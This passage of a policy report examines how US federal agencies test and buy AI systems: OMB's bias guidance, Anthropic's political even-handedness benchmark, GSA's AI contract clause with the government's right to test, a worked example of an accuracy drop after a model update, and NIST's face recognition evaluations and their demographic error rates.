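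Relying on documents is defensible. Existing documents cost vendors little to provide, and a vendor can describe its bias tests without giving competitors its weights or training methods. M-26-04 does not prevent an agency from putting its own questions to a model, and some of the enhanced items, such as tools for comparing answers, would help. Hickok anticipated the complaint about cost and answered that worries about paperwork should not outweigh people's rights and safety.

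The freedom to test is less useful if agencies aren't required to test, because a contracting officer who already has a model card on file has little reason to do more. It is also less useful if agencies have no good test to run.

### The difficulty of measuring neutrality

The developer Anthropic published one such test, with its data and grading instructions, in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The test gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political positions, such as one for a Democratic health policy and another for a Republican one. The test includes 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories, jokes and analysis.

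An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compared and graded the two answers. It counted them as even-handed if the tested model had helped both sides with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The grader separately recorded whether the answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the tested model refused to help.

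| Model | Even-handedness score | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic designed the test and used one of its own models as the grader, but its models did not come first, which is some evidence against bias in their favor. The company also had other models grade a sample. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on whether the answers were even-handed in 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise.

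The two graders' disagreements followed a pattern, however. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed because one answer was politely evasive, noting that the issue was complex without doing what the user had asked. The graders differed most over Llama 4, so its low score depends partly on whether a polite evasion counts as bias.

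The comparison has other weaknesses, most of which Anthropic acknowledged. The test covers mainly American politics, gives every topic equal weight and assesses single answers rather than whole conversations. Two of the models had no system prompt, although Anthropic had found that these prompts can noticeably change the result. Anthropic tested Claude with the prompt from its consumer chatbot, so an agency that builds its own service on the model with a different prompt may get different results. Anthropic also trains Claude to fit its own understanding of even-handedness, so the same idea of fairness shapes both the model and the test.

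The choice of measure can also affect how models compare. Opus 4.1 scored only one point higher than Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness, but it acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, compared with 35% for Sonnet. OMB does not say which measure an agency should use.

OMB also does not say what to do when its two principles conflict. When the evidence on a question mostly supports one side, a model can write equally well-supported essays for both sides only by overstating the weaker case or leaving things out of the stronger one. It would do well on even-handedness but badly on truth-seeking.

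Tests that ask models for their own answers, instead of help with an argument, have produced quite different results. In June 2026 *The Washington Post* put political questions to several models. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, Grok leaned left more often than not, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. The newspaper limited answers to 30 words, according to a summary in AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), which leaves little room for a second point of view. A critic replied in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* that the method was unsound.

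Swedish researchers had six models write about 148,000 texts, using 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues, and compared the texts with the positions of Sweden's parties. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reported that the models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics and that GPT's texts were mostly neutral. Grok was the exception, especially on migration, crime and gender. Grok thus came close to the top of Anthropic's test, leaned left in the *Post*'s and differed from every other model in the Swedish one. The tests used different model versions, questions and countries, so all three results may be right. But a vendor that has to report "bias evaluations" could choose the most favorable result.

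How a test treats refusals can also change a model's score. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compared how models analysed pairs of legally equivalent situations involving different countries. One version of the Chinese model Qwen3.5 rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of pairs, and another did so in 14.2%, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. Excluding pairs with refusals or rejected premises substantially reduced the measured bias of both Qwen models. Including or excluding these pairs is defensible, but an agency that sees only the final score won't know which the vendor did.

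An agency could still run a useful test cheaply. Anthropic's full set is 2,700 requests, and anyone can download it. That includes vendors, so the agency would do better to write its own pairs about subjects its staff or the public will raise. In October 2026 Anthropic reported 99% even-handedness for three newer models, and The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) tested two of them on 36 pairs of its own. Each passed between 34 and 36. An agency would need more than 36 pairs, because a model that treats one pair in twenty unfairly would still get a perfect score on a test that size about one time in six.

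### What vendors' documents reveal

If agencies rely on documents instead, the quality of those documents matters. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the AI FactSheet, a form that state and local governments in the GovAI Coalition give to companies that want to sell them AI. It asks 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and independent evaluations. The researchers collected 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

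Two of the researchers independently scored each form from 1 to 3, using a published rubric for how much a vendor discloses, and then resolved their disagreements. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 earning the top score. On training data, 22 received the lowest score, often for phrases such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one vendors gave no performance results, though 18 of them mentioned a way of measuring performance. Other vendors gave a number that a buyer could not interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported results on a publicly available dataset, so buyers could not compare products.

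The interviews help explain these gaps. Some vendors treated the form as advertising, since the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable list. They also feared that anything they wrote to a government would reach competitors through public records requests. One said of the company's methods, "that's our edge". Others had built their products on another company's model and did not know how that company had trained it, a problem OMB foresaw with resellers. Agency staff often lacked the expertise to interpret a detailed answer.

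These forms were voluntary, and many came from small companies selling to cities. A federal agency can make disclosure a condition of payment, and the largest LLM developers already publish long documents with many test results. The study therefore does not predict what federal agencies will receive, but it does show how little an open-ended question can produce when nobody specifies what counts as an answer. M-26-04 is similarly open-ended about model cards. The rubric measured how much vendors disclosed, not whether the disclosures were true. Kuehnert and colleagues concluded that the forms were a good way to begin a conversation with a vendor, but that serious assessment would probably also need independent audits, pilots or tests of the system.

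### Two departments' versions

M-26-04 leaves agencies room to ask for more than documents, and the Department of Energy did so in May 2026. Its letter to contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), requires AI systems to be tested for accuracy, bias, security weaknesses and robustness before they go into operation. It also calls for "independent testing", including paired-prompt comparisons like Anthropic's.

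The contract clause attached to the letter requires the vendor to test its own system for bias, check again every year that it complies, and give the government a summary on request. The evaluations use "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which leaves it unclear who writes the questions. The results will be much more informative if the department writes the questions and keeps them secret until the test than if the vendor proposes them and an official approves them. Under the clause, the department can also identify bias itself, make the vendor fix it at no extra cost, and withhold payment if the vendor doesn't.

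The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline for updating agency policies. John Tenaglia, who directs its contracting policy, told the military departments and defence agencies that compliance with the White House's directives was mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates he supplied. The office that needs the AI uses one to select which disclosures to require. Another gives standard wording that tells bidders which documents to submit. The last gives wording for the contract itself.

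The three mainly make the documents a formal part of each bid, so a company has to supply them while still competing for the work. As Harper describes them, none adds a test by the Pentagon, an outside laboratory or even the vendor. Tenaglia allowed each part of the department to adapt the wording to the risk of a particular purchase, so a program office could add its own test, but it would have to write that requirement itself.

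## The General Services Administration's AI contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts from which other federal agencies order goods and services. In 2026 it wrote clause 552.239-7001, which gives the government a contractual right to run its own tests on a vendor's language model. The Pentagon's templates lack this right. GSA published two drafts, took comments on both, and made the final version mandatory for new solicitations from 19 October 2026. It kept the right to test in each revision but softened many of the related duties.

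### The March draft

GSA released the first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026, when it gave advance notice of an update to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of pre-negotiated contracts. Vendors had two weeks to comment. On 19 March, GSA extended the deadline to 3 April and removed the clause from that update, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

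This draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would let the government run automated assessments "at any time using its own benchmarks". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. The tests would cover the system "as deployed and configured for government users", including any prompts and filters the vendor added to the underlying model. The vendor would have to provide tools and interfaces for running the tests. The government could share the results with the vendor but would not have to reveal its test data or methods.

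The draft also classed the test material as government data, which a vendor may not use to train its models. This partly solves a problem with OMB's rule that vendors should not have access to test data. A vendor that hosts a model receives every question during testing, so the agency cannot keep the questions entirely secret. Under the draft, training on them would breach the contract, though an agency would have trouble detecting it.

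The draft required vendors to evaluate their systems regularly against verified factual sources, but this duty excluded the outputs the systems produced for the government, so only the government's own tests would show how a system performed on an agency's work. The agency and the vendor could agree to change the terms on model updates for a particular order, but the draft did not list the government's right to test among the terms they could change.

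### Two rounds of objections

The March draft applied to any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" and banned foreign AI systems. It also made the prime contractor (the company that signs with the government) responsible for the compliance of every company whose AI it used. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), an association of contractors, warned that needless burdens could drive companies out of the federal market and leave agencies less secure.

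GSA published a second draft in June, in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), and took comments until 3 August. This draft covered only LLMs that process government data and exempted purchases in which the LLM was incidental. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) called the exemption an important concession but expected disputes over what counted as incidental. Another law firm, Venable (2026), noted that the ban on foreign AI also appeared to be gone. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the risk-based screening of foreign ownership that replaced the ban (comments summarised in PSC, 2026).

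The revised clause barely changed the government's right to test AI systems. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* noted that the government could still test without warning and did not have to disclose its benchmarks in advance.

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. The main dispute was over responsibility for a model that one company builds and another sells. GSA had written four sets of "flowdown" terms that a prime contractor must pass on to developers, operators, integrators and service providers. Nvidia objected that a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download may never see government data and could not comply. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, objected to being held responsible for models it did not control. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that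 GSA had no independent authority to issue a government-wide rule, as K. Sophie Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

The Coalition for Government Procurement, a contractors' group, told GSA that companies in these roles generally cannot "guarantee model neutrality". In its second set of comments (2026), it also complained that the phrase "processed by a LLM" was ambiguous and that the clause still departed from common commercial practice.

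The objection about control is strong when it concerns how a model was trained, since a reseller cannot retrain another company's model. It is a weaker argument against testing, because a reseller can usually let the government send questions to the product it sells, even if the reseller cannot explain or correct the answers.

### What GSA changed

The table compares the main terms. Its sources for the final clause are Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) and Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Its source for the June limit on costs is the law firm Alston & Bird.

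| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data, unless incidental | Products in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Government testing | Yes, with its own benchmarks | Yes, with its own benchmarks | Yes, with its own benchmarks |
| Neutrality | Vendor makes "commercial efforts" to provide a neutral tool; DEI named as a dogma | Neutral tool; DEI no longer named | "Reasonable efforts" to make answers accurate and objective |
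| Suspension of use | Until the vendor resolves performance problems | Until the vendor resolves performance problems | At any time |
| Other companies | Prime contractor answers for all of them | Separate terms for four roles | Terms pass only to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Vendor's share of removal costs after termination for cause | All reasonable costs | Up to a percentage of the contract's value | Up to 25% of the affected order |

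Most of the changes favor vendors, but the one on suspension favors the government. In both drafts, GSA tied suspension to performance problems and implied that it would end once the vendor had fixed them. The final clause contains neither limit, so an agency can stop using a model without testing it first.

GSA also reduced the vendor's duty to help with testing. Under the March draft, vendors "must provide" the tools and interfaces. The final clause requires only their best efforts to do so, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post that recommends the clause as a model for private buyers.

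### How a class deviation takes effect

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which let it skip formal rulemaking for the time being. The deviation is part of a memorandum, RGO-2026-01, which Jeffrey Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, signed in January 2026 and has since extended part by part. GSA added the AI clause in late September.

According to the July edition, Koses's *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (2026), GSA's contracting officers must follow the new text instead of the published regulation. They may use it before its effective date and must use it for solicitations issued on or after that date. A deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation after another round of public comment.

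Contracting officers can also add the clause to an existing contract, but only "with appropriate consideration", meaning the vendor must get something of value in return. A vendor with a long contract therefore has some bargaining power. GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule in an update scheduled for 6 November 2026. Many agencies order through the Schedule, so this update matters more than the deviation's effect on GSA's own purchases. In the March draft, GSA defined "the Government" as any entity entitled to buy through the Schedule, so an agency ordering a chatbot there would have had the same testing right as GSA.

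This procedure let GSA respond to new products without waiting for a formal rule, but a later administrator can withdraw the clause just as quickly. Koses also wrote that GSA did not expect to publish marked-up versions showing the changes to each part, and suggested that readers use AI tools to compare the texts.

### The final terms

The clause covers chatbots, AI agents and document or productivity tools with a built-in LLM, if the LLM is a material feature and either receives or produces government data. It does not cover a model that a contractor uses only on its own internal systems. If staff use a word processor's writing assistant on agency documents, the word processor could fall under the clause even if OMB's exemption for common commercial products applied to it.

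When the clause applies, it overrides conflicting terms in the vendor's standard agreements, including those users accept by clicking a button. A vendor therefore can't use a standard ban on benchmarking to block a government test.

The prime contractor must use best efforts to vet its subcontractors and must report a material violation of the clause to the contracting officer within 72 hours. It must also pass the terms on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM handling government data. This requirement is close to Nvidia's earlier request that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

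A prime contractor doesn't have to pass the rules on foreign origin and control down to the developers of "fully open" models or other open-source components. A model is fully open if its developer has published its architecture, weights, code and data. The exception doesn't cover "open-weight" models, whose developers have published the weights but not the training code and data. More than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed a letter in July urging the government to protect open-weight models.

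The government may assess an LLM for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors" that it chooses. The vendor must report any material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less accurate or truthful. The notice is due within seven calendar days of the vendor identifying the change, and must describe the change's purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and any harm the vendor found. Zava points out that the notice may arrive after the new version is already in use.

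Under a separate term, a vendor replacing a model must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the successor alongside the old model for at least 30 days if it is a major version, or 15 days if it is minor. If another company controls the model, the prime contractor need only pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available.

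When an agency terminates an order for cause, the vendor's share of the removal costs is capped at 25% of the order's price. The cap protects small vendors from an open-ended bill, but it leaves agencies with little compensation when the price is low. xAI's 2025 contract, described in the previous section, offers Grok for $0.42 per agency. At that price, a vendor would owe at most about ten cents, even if the agency had spent months building the model into its systems.

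### Reactions to the final clause

GSA removed most references to OMB's "unbiased AI principles" from the clause. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" and said the changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually" (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). GSA could not drop the subject entirely, because President Trump's order on the principles still binds agencies. The clause no longer lists the principles, but vendors must still supply related documents and testing methods on request.

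Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worried that officials could label material ideological as a reason to reject a vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another civil liberties group, thought the shorter clause left less room for "political weaponization" than the drafts, though an official could still use the language on objectivity to pressure a vendor.

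The final terms, taken together, make McSherry's concern more serious. The vendor no longer promises neutrality, but the government can test for ideological content under its own definition, keep the test secret and suspend the model whatever the result. A vendor that wants to keep the government as a customer may adjust its model to what it guesses officials want.

Industry groups were less satisfied. Ross Nodurft, who directs the Alliance for Digital Innovation, saw many improvements but said several terms could still keep technology companies out of the public sector.

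### What the clause leaves open about testing

GSA's clause gives the government the right to test AI systems but doesn't require it to. An agency can order a chatbot under the clause without ever running a benchmark, unless an OMB memorandum requires a test for that use.

The clause also leaves the choice of test method and pass mark to the agency. This is reasonable for a contract that covers many products. But if the order doesn't state a pass mark, a vendor can't tell beforehand how well its model has to perform, and the agency will find it harder to show afterwards that the vendor broke a promise.

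The terms for access are similarly vague. The March draft required an automated interface but did not specify how many questions the government could send, who would pay for the usage, or whether testers could turn off filters to find which part of a system caused an error. A benchmark of 10,000 long documents could be expensive on a service that charges by the amount of text. The change to "best efforts" gives a vendor more room to argue about these details.

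The March draft protected the vendor's confidential documents from disclosure and let the government keep its own tests secret. It contained no instruction for agencies to publish their test results or share them with one another.

Secret benchmarks also make it hard for a vendor to contest a result. Answer keys contain mistakes, and a vendor that sees only its score can't find them. An agency could reduce this problem by showing the vendor a sample of the disputed questions and then retiring them. If an agency ends an order for cause, the vendor can bring a claim under the general law on contract disputes and appeal to a board or a court. A suspension would be harder to challenge, because the clause allows one at any time.

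GSA did not give outside auditors a separate role. But the March draft would have let authorised government contractors use the system, so an agency could probably have hired a private laboratory to run its tests. GSA narrowed that licence in June, so an agency that wants outside testers would be wise to name them in its order.

### The tools for running the tests

The March draft named no benchmark or testing platform. GSA could use USAi, a platform it launched in August 2025, where federal agencies can try models from several companies and compare them before buying one.

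USAi is less suited to checking a product already in use. A model on a shared platform runs with that platform's settings, while a vendor's product may add its own instructions, filters and document search. Zava similarly argues that a private buyer learns little about its actual service from a demonstration on a separate connection to the model. The right to test the deployed system therefore matters, and the agency needs a working interface from each vendor.

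The software is also easier to obtain than tests specific to an agency's work. An agency could run Anthropic's public test of political even-handedness, for example, through such an interface. But nobody publishes a test of whether a model reads one agency's claim forms correctly, so the agency's staff have to build and maintain one.

### When an updated model does worse

Suppose an agency places a $2 million order for an LLM-based assistant that will read 100,000 benefit claims a year and list any missing documents. Before the assistant goes into use, staff identify the missing documents in 1,000 old claims, test the assistant on those claims and save its answers. Some months later, the vendor replaces the model with a minor new version, and the agency repeats the test.

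| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 880 | 60 | 940 |
| Old model wrong | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Total | 905 | 95 | 1,000 |

Accuracy has fallen from 94% to 90.5%. If the test claims are typical, the assistant will make about 3,500 more mistakes a year. The fall is very unlikely to be chance. Only the old model was right on 60 claims, and only the new model was right on 25. If the two models were equally good, a split that uneven would occur far less than once in a thousand tests. With only 100 test claims, the agency might have seen a split of 6 to 3, and an equally good new model would do at least that badly by chance about one time in four.

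The vendor should have used reasonable efforts to offer the new version 15 days before withdrawing the old one. If it did, the agency could have found the problem before it affected any claimant and asked for a delay. But the March draft gave the agency no power to veto an update and did not define "major" or "minor". If the vendor did not offer the new version early, the agency can compare the two versions only because it saved the old answers.

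The vendor's duty to notify the agency depends on what the vendor knew. If its own tests had shown a material loss of accuracy, it had seven days to report it. But if its tests covered only general knowledge and coding, on which the new version improved, it had identified no decline and had nothing to report. A vendor that tests carefully therefore has more to disclose than one that tests very little.

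The agency can now share its results with the vendor, with or without the 60 claims that went wrong, and suspend the assistant while staff read the claims themselves. The March draft did not require the vendor to restore the old model or specify whether the agency would keep paying during a suspension.

Ending the order for cause is harder. The vendor promised reasonable efforts towards accuracy, and a fall of 3.5 points does not prove that it failed to make them. The agency would have a much stronger case if the order had required the assistant to score at least 93% on the agency's own test after every update. If the agency then terminated for cause and spent $700,000 on removing the assistant, the vendor would owe at most $500,000, a quarter of the order's value, and the agency would pay the rest.

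The vendor may also have had little choice about the update. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire a Claude model on 30 November. A contractor whose product ran on that model had until 7 October to pass the notice on, which would leave the agency 54 days to test a replacement and decide whether to keep the product.

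## Face recognition tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology

Developers of face recognition software send it to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department laboratory, for testing. NIST runs the software on photographs the developers never see, then publishes the results under each algorithm's name. By contrast, an agency that tests a model hosted by the vendor, as GSA's clause allows, cannot keep its test questions from the vendor.

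NIST has split its former Face Recognition Vendor Test into two series that run continuously. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) tests whether software can tell who is in a picture, and a companion series covers other tasks, such as estimating a person's age. One update of the FRTE results for comparing pairs of photos included the first algorithms from two companies and new ones from half a dozen returning developers, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

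### From submission to publication

Any organisation can enter NIST's face recognition tests for free. The developer adapts its software to a published programming interface and runs it through a validation package before submitting it, as Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* explains. NIST tests the software as a black box, so developers don't have to reveal how it works. In the main tracks, NIST limits each developer to one submission every four months, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016). The limit slows developers from tuning their products to the hidden photographs by trial and error.

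NIST tests face recognition software on photographs collected through government work. Its largest published study used mugshots, visa and immigration application photos, and pictures of travellers at the border, from databases held by the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the FBI. These records show who is in each picture, so NIST can check the software's results on millions of images.

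The software converts each photo into a list of numbers, called a template, and compares two templates to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system treats the photos as showing the same person. Each developer uses its own scale, such as 0 to 1 or 300 to 10,000. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that no score is the probability of a match.

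NIST's public tables list each algorithm by name, with its submission date and error rates, so customers can see poor results as easily as good ones.

### The two error rates

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photos of the same person that score below it.

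Suppose NIST runs an algorithm on 10,000 pairs of photos that each show the same person and a million pairs that each show two different people. The results at three thresholds might look like this.

| Threshold | Same-person pairs rejected | False non-match rate | Different-person pairs accepted | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 70 | 100 | 1% | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
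| 80 | 300 | 3% | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 80 removes 99% of the false matches but rejects six times as many genuine pairs. The right setting depends on the use. At the door of a secure building, a false match may admit an intruder, while a false non-match usually means an employee has to try again.

Because of this trade-off, neither error rate is informative without the other, and a vendor can also advertise almost any false match rate by setting the threshold high enough. To compare algorithms fairly, NIST sets each one's threshold to produce the same false match rate and then reports how many genuine pairs it rejects. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, for example, reports false non-match rates with each algorithm's threshold set to give an overall false match rate of 1 in 100,000.

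### Searching a database

Checking a traveller against a passport takes one comparison, but finding an unknown person in a database may take millions, each of which could produce a false match. If the false match rate is *f* and the database holds *N* other people, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, which is close to *Nf* when *Nf* is small.

NIST gives an example with a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, and the software never matches a woman with a man. A woman who isn't in the database has about an 18% chance of matching someone who is, compared with 0.8% for a man, even though women make up a fifth of the database.

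The formula assumes that the software compares the new photo with each stored photo individually. Some products use faster search methods or adjust the scores based on the other photos in the database, so NIST tests searches separately from one-to-one comparisons.

### The 2019 study of demographic differences

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, NIST researchers Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) measured how the error rates of face recognition algorithms differ by sex, age, and race or country of birth. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. They kept each algorithm's threshold fixed, as most real systems do, and measured both false positive and false negative rates for each group.

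The study used "false positive" for a false match in either a comparison or a search. False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. On the immigration application photos, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. But several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. False positives were also more common among women than men, and among children and the elderly than middle-aged adults.

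The groups with the highest false negative rates differed by type of photograph. In mugshots, which police take under standardised conditions, the rates were highest for Asian and American Indian people. In the lower-quality border photographs, they were generally highest for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. An agency that tested only on mugshots could therefore have been wrong about which travellers its system would most often fail to recognise.

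The algorithms also differed greatly from one another, so the general claim that "face recognition is biased" is a poor guide to any particular product. When NIST released the study, it pointed out that the most equitable algorithms for searching databases were also among the most accurate, which weakens the argument that buyers have to give up accuracy to get equal treatment.

### Current results

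The 2019 figures are out of date for most products. NIST wrote in December 2025 that some developers had since addressed the gaps between groups. The leading algorithms are now very accurate and tolerate poor photos better than before.

False match rates still differ widely between demographic groups. In NIST's 2025 analysis, an algorithm from the company Innovatrics had a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35. At the same threshold, the rate for Nigerian women over 65 was about 1 in 72, more than 200 times as high. Each figure comes from comparing different people of the same sex, age group and country, which is a harder test than comparing random strangers.

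Algorithms differ just as widely in database searches. With one algorithm, searches for women who weren't in NIST's test database returned false positives about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Part of the gap arises because the database held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, but both algorithms searched the same database. NIST advises system owners to set the threshold for the group with the most false positives. This reduces false positives for that group, but the system will then fail to recognise more people in every group.

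### How the results enter procurement

Biometric Update reports that vendors competing for public and private contracts often need a NIST evaluation to be considered, and that some contracts explicitly require one. A solicitation can require bidders to have entered the test, or set a maximum false non-match rate at a stated false match rate. Vendors also advertise their results. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), for example, announced in August that its algorithm had achieved top performance in NIST's latest test of database searches.

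NIST does not treat its face recognition test as a basis for approval. In the June 2026 talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) listed certification and procurement as uses the benchmarks are not meant for. Each buyer has to decide which error rate is acceptable. NIST does run a pass-or-fail test for fingerprint software, MINEX III, which it says establishes whether the software complies with the standard for federal employees' identity cards.

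NIST publishes several rankings of face recognition algorithms, so a solicitation that asks only for a "top-ranked" algorithm lets the vendor choose which ranking to use. One ranking suits investigators who will look through a list of possible matches, and another suits automatic gates, where false positives must be rare. An algorithm can do well on one and less well on the other.

NIST tests prototypes that developers submit, not finished commercial products, so an agency's contract needs to specify that the agency will receive the algorithm NIST tested or a better one. The agency also needs a way to replace that algorithm later. Grother showed two photos of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, that algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched easily but two from 2014 did not. An agency on a long contract could still be using the older kind of software, and Grother recommended writing regular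 upgrades into contracts.

### Homeland Security's scenario tests

NIST tests face recognition algorithms on existing photographs. DHS also runs scenario tests, in which volunteers use a complete system in a mock-up of the place where it will operate. Scenario tests can reveal problems that NIST's test would miss, such as a camera that is too low for tall travellers or people not knowing where to look.

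DHS has held some of these tests as competitions, called Biometric Technology Rallies. The vendor Paravision's *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind* advertises a 100% identification rate across demographic groups in the 2021 and 2022 rallies. A system that recognised every volunteer in a test of 500 people could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.6%. NIST's millions of images can measure much rarer errors, so the two kinds of test work best together.

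Agencies within the department can also request tests for their own needs. In October 2025, Customs and Border Protection asked the DHS science directorate for ways to confirm that people on foot had left the country, and the directorate held a demonstration in spring 2026, according to Executive Gov.

### The 2023 directive and its uncertain status

On 11 September 2023, DHS issued Directive 026-11, which required thorough testing of all the department's uses of face recognition (copy of the announcement in NMNN, 2023). The directive also set up a process for approving new uses. Under it, a face match should not be the sole basis for civil enforcement, such as an immigration arrest.

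In January 2025 DHS published a report that the directive required, covering eight priority uses. The reviews drew on direct testing, statistics from daily operations and third-party test results, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*.

It is unclear whether the DHS directive on face recognition is still in force. The text was on the DHS website on 14 February 2025 but disappeared shortly afterwards, and DHS now labels the page "archived content". Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website* classes this as a change in practice and records no formal repeal. A department can keep an internal rule in effect without publishing it. But Ban the Cams' *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* (2026) reports that DHS has removed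 its department-wide limits on face recognition, which suggests that at least those limits no longer apply.

Vendors and the public therefore can't rely on the directive to guarantee a test. OMB's 2025 rules still require DHS to test high-impact AI before using it, but they are less specific about face recognition, and the department's chief AI officer can waive them.

### Errors outside the laboratory

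Mobile Fortify, the face recognition app that immigration agents use on the street, shows how much the conditions of a deployed system can differ from those of NIST's test. The app, developed by the Japanese company NEC, draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). If software compared one face with all of those images at a false match rate of one in a million, it would produce about 1,200 false matches. DHS could avoid that with a stricter threshold, a smaller set of images or a different search method, but it would then need a test of the app with those settings.

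The photos are also worse. Grother described a "capture envelope", the range of lighting, angle, sharpness and other conditions within which an algorithm works. This envelope has become very wide. In one demonstration, ten algorithms picked out his 2004 portrait from among those of 12 million other people, even when the new photo was in shadow or showed his head turned by 90 degrees. Outside the envelope, a bad photo can prevent a match, but it can also give different people a high similarity score, as Grother showed by comparing tiny images of 32 by 24 pixels.

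Aging between photos causes errors even when the photos are good. A 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when the database photo was from their early teens and the new one was taken ten years later. Some other algorithms did much better.

Critics writing in *Tech Policy Press* argued that NIST's images are "overly ideal" compared with those from real deployments. NIST accepted that it doesn't have pictures with every possible defect, but replied that false matches vary between groups even when the photos are good. This is a sound defence of NIST's demographic findings, but it doesn't help an agency estimate how often its own cameras will fail. Grother and colleagues had already advised system owners in 2019 to test their own algorithm on their own images.

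Operators can also change the error rate without changing the software. In Grother's example, a search with a threshold of 45 returns nothing, so the investigator lowers the threshold to 42 and gets two leads, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. A false positive rate measured at 45 no longer applies to that search.

Police often use no threshold, so their system returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, for every search. If the person isn't in the database, all 50 are wrong, and a human reviewer has to reject every one to avoid a misidentification. Grother and colleagues did not study human review, but cited evidence that people are often poor at comparing unfamiliar faces. Grother's 2026 talk mentioned two men whom police wrongly arrested after face searches, Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey.

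A reviewer offers little protection if the agency lets staff treat the software's result as final. According to Ban the Cams, Mobile Fortify produces leads rather than positive identifications. Yet a group of civil society organisations wrote in EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (2025) that agents apparently may treat a match as definitive proof of someone's immigration status, even when other evidence contradicts it.

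### Why the method suits face recognition

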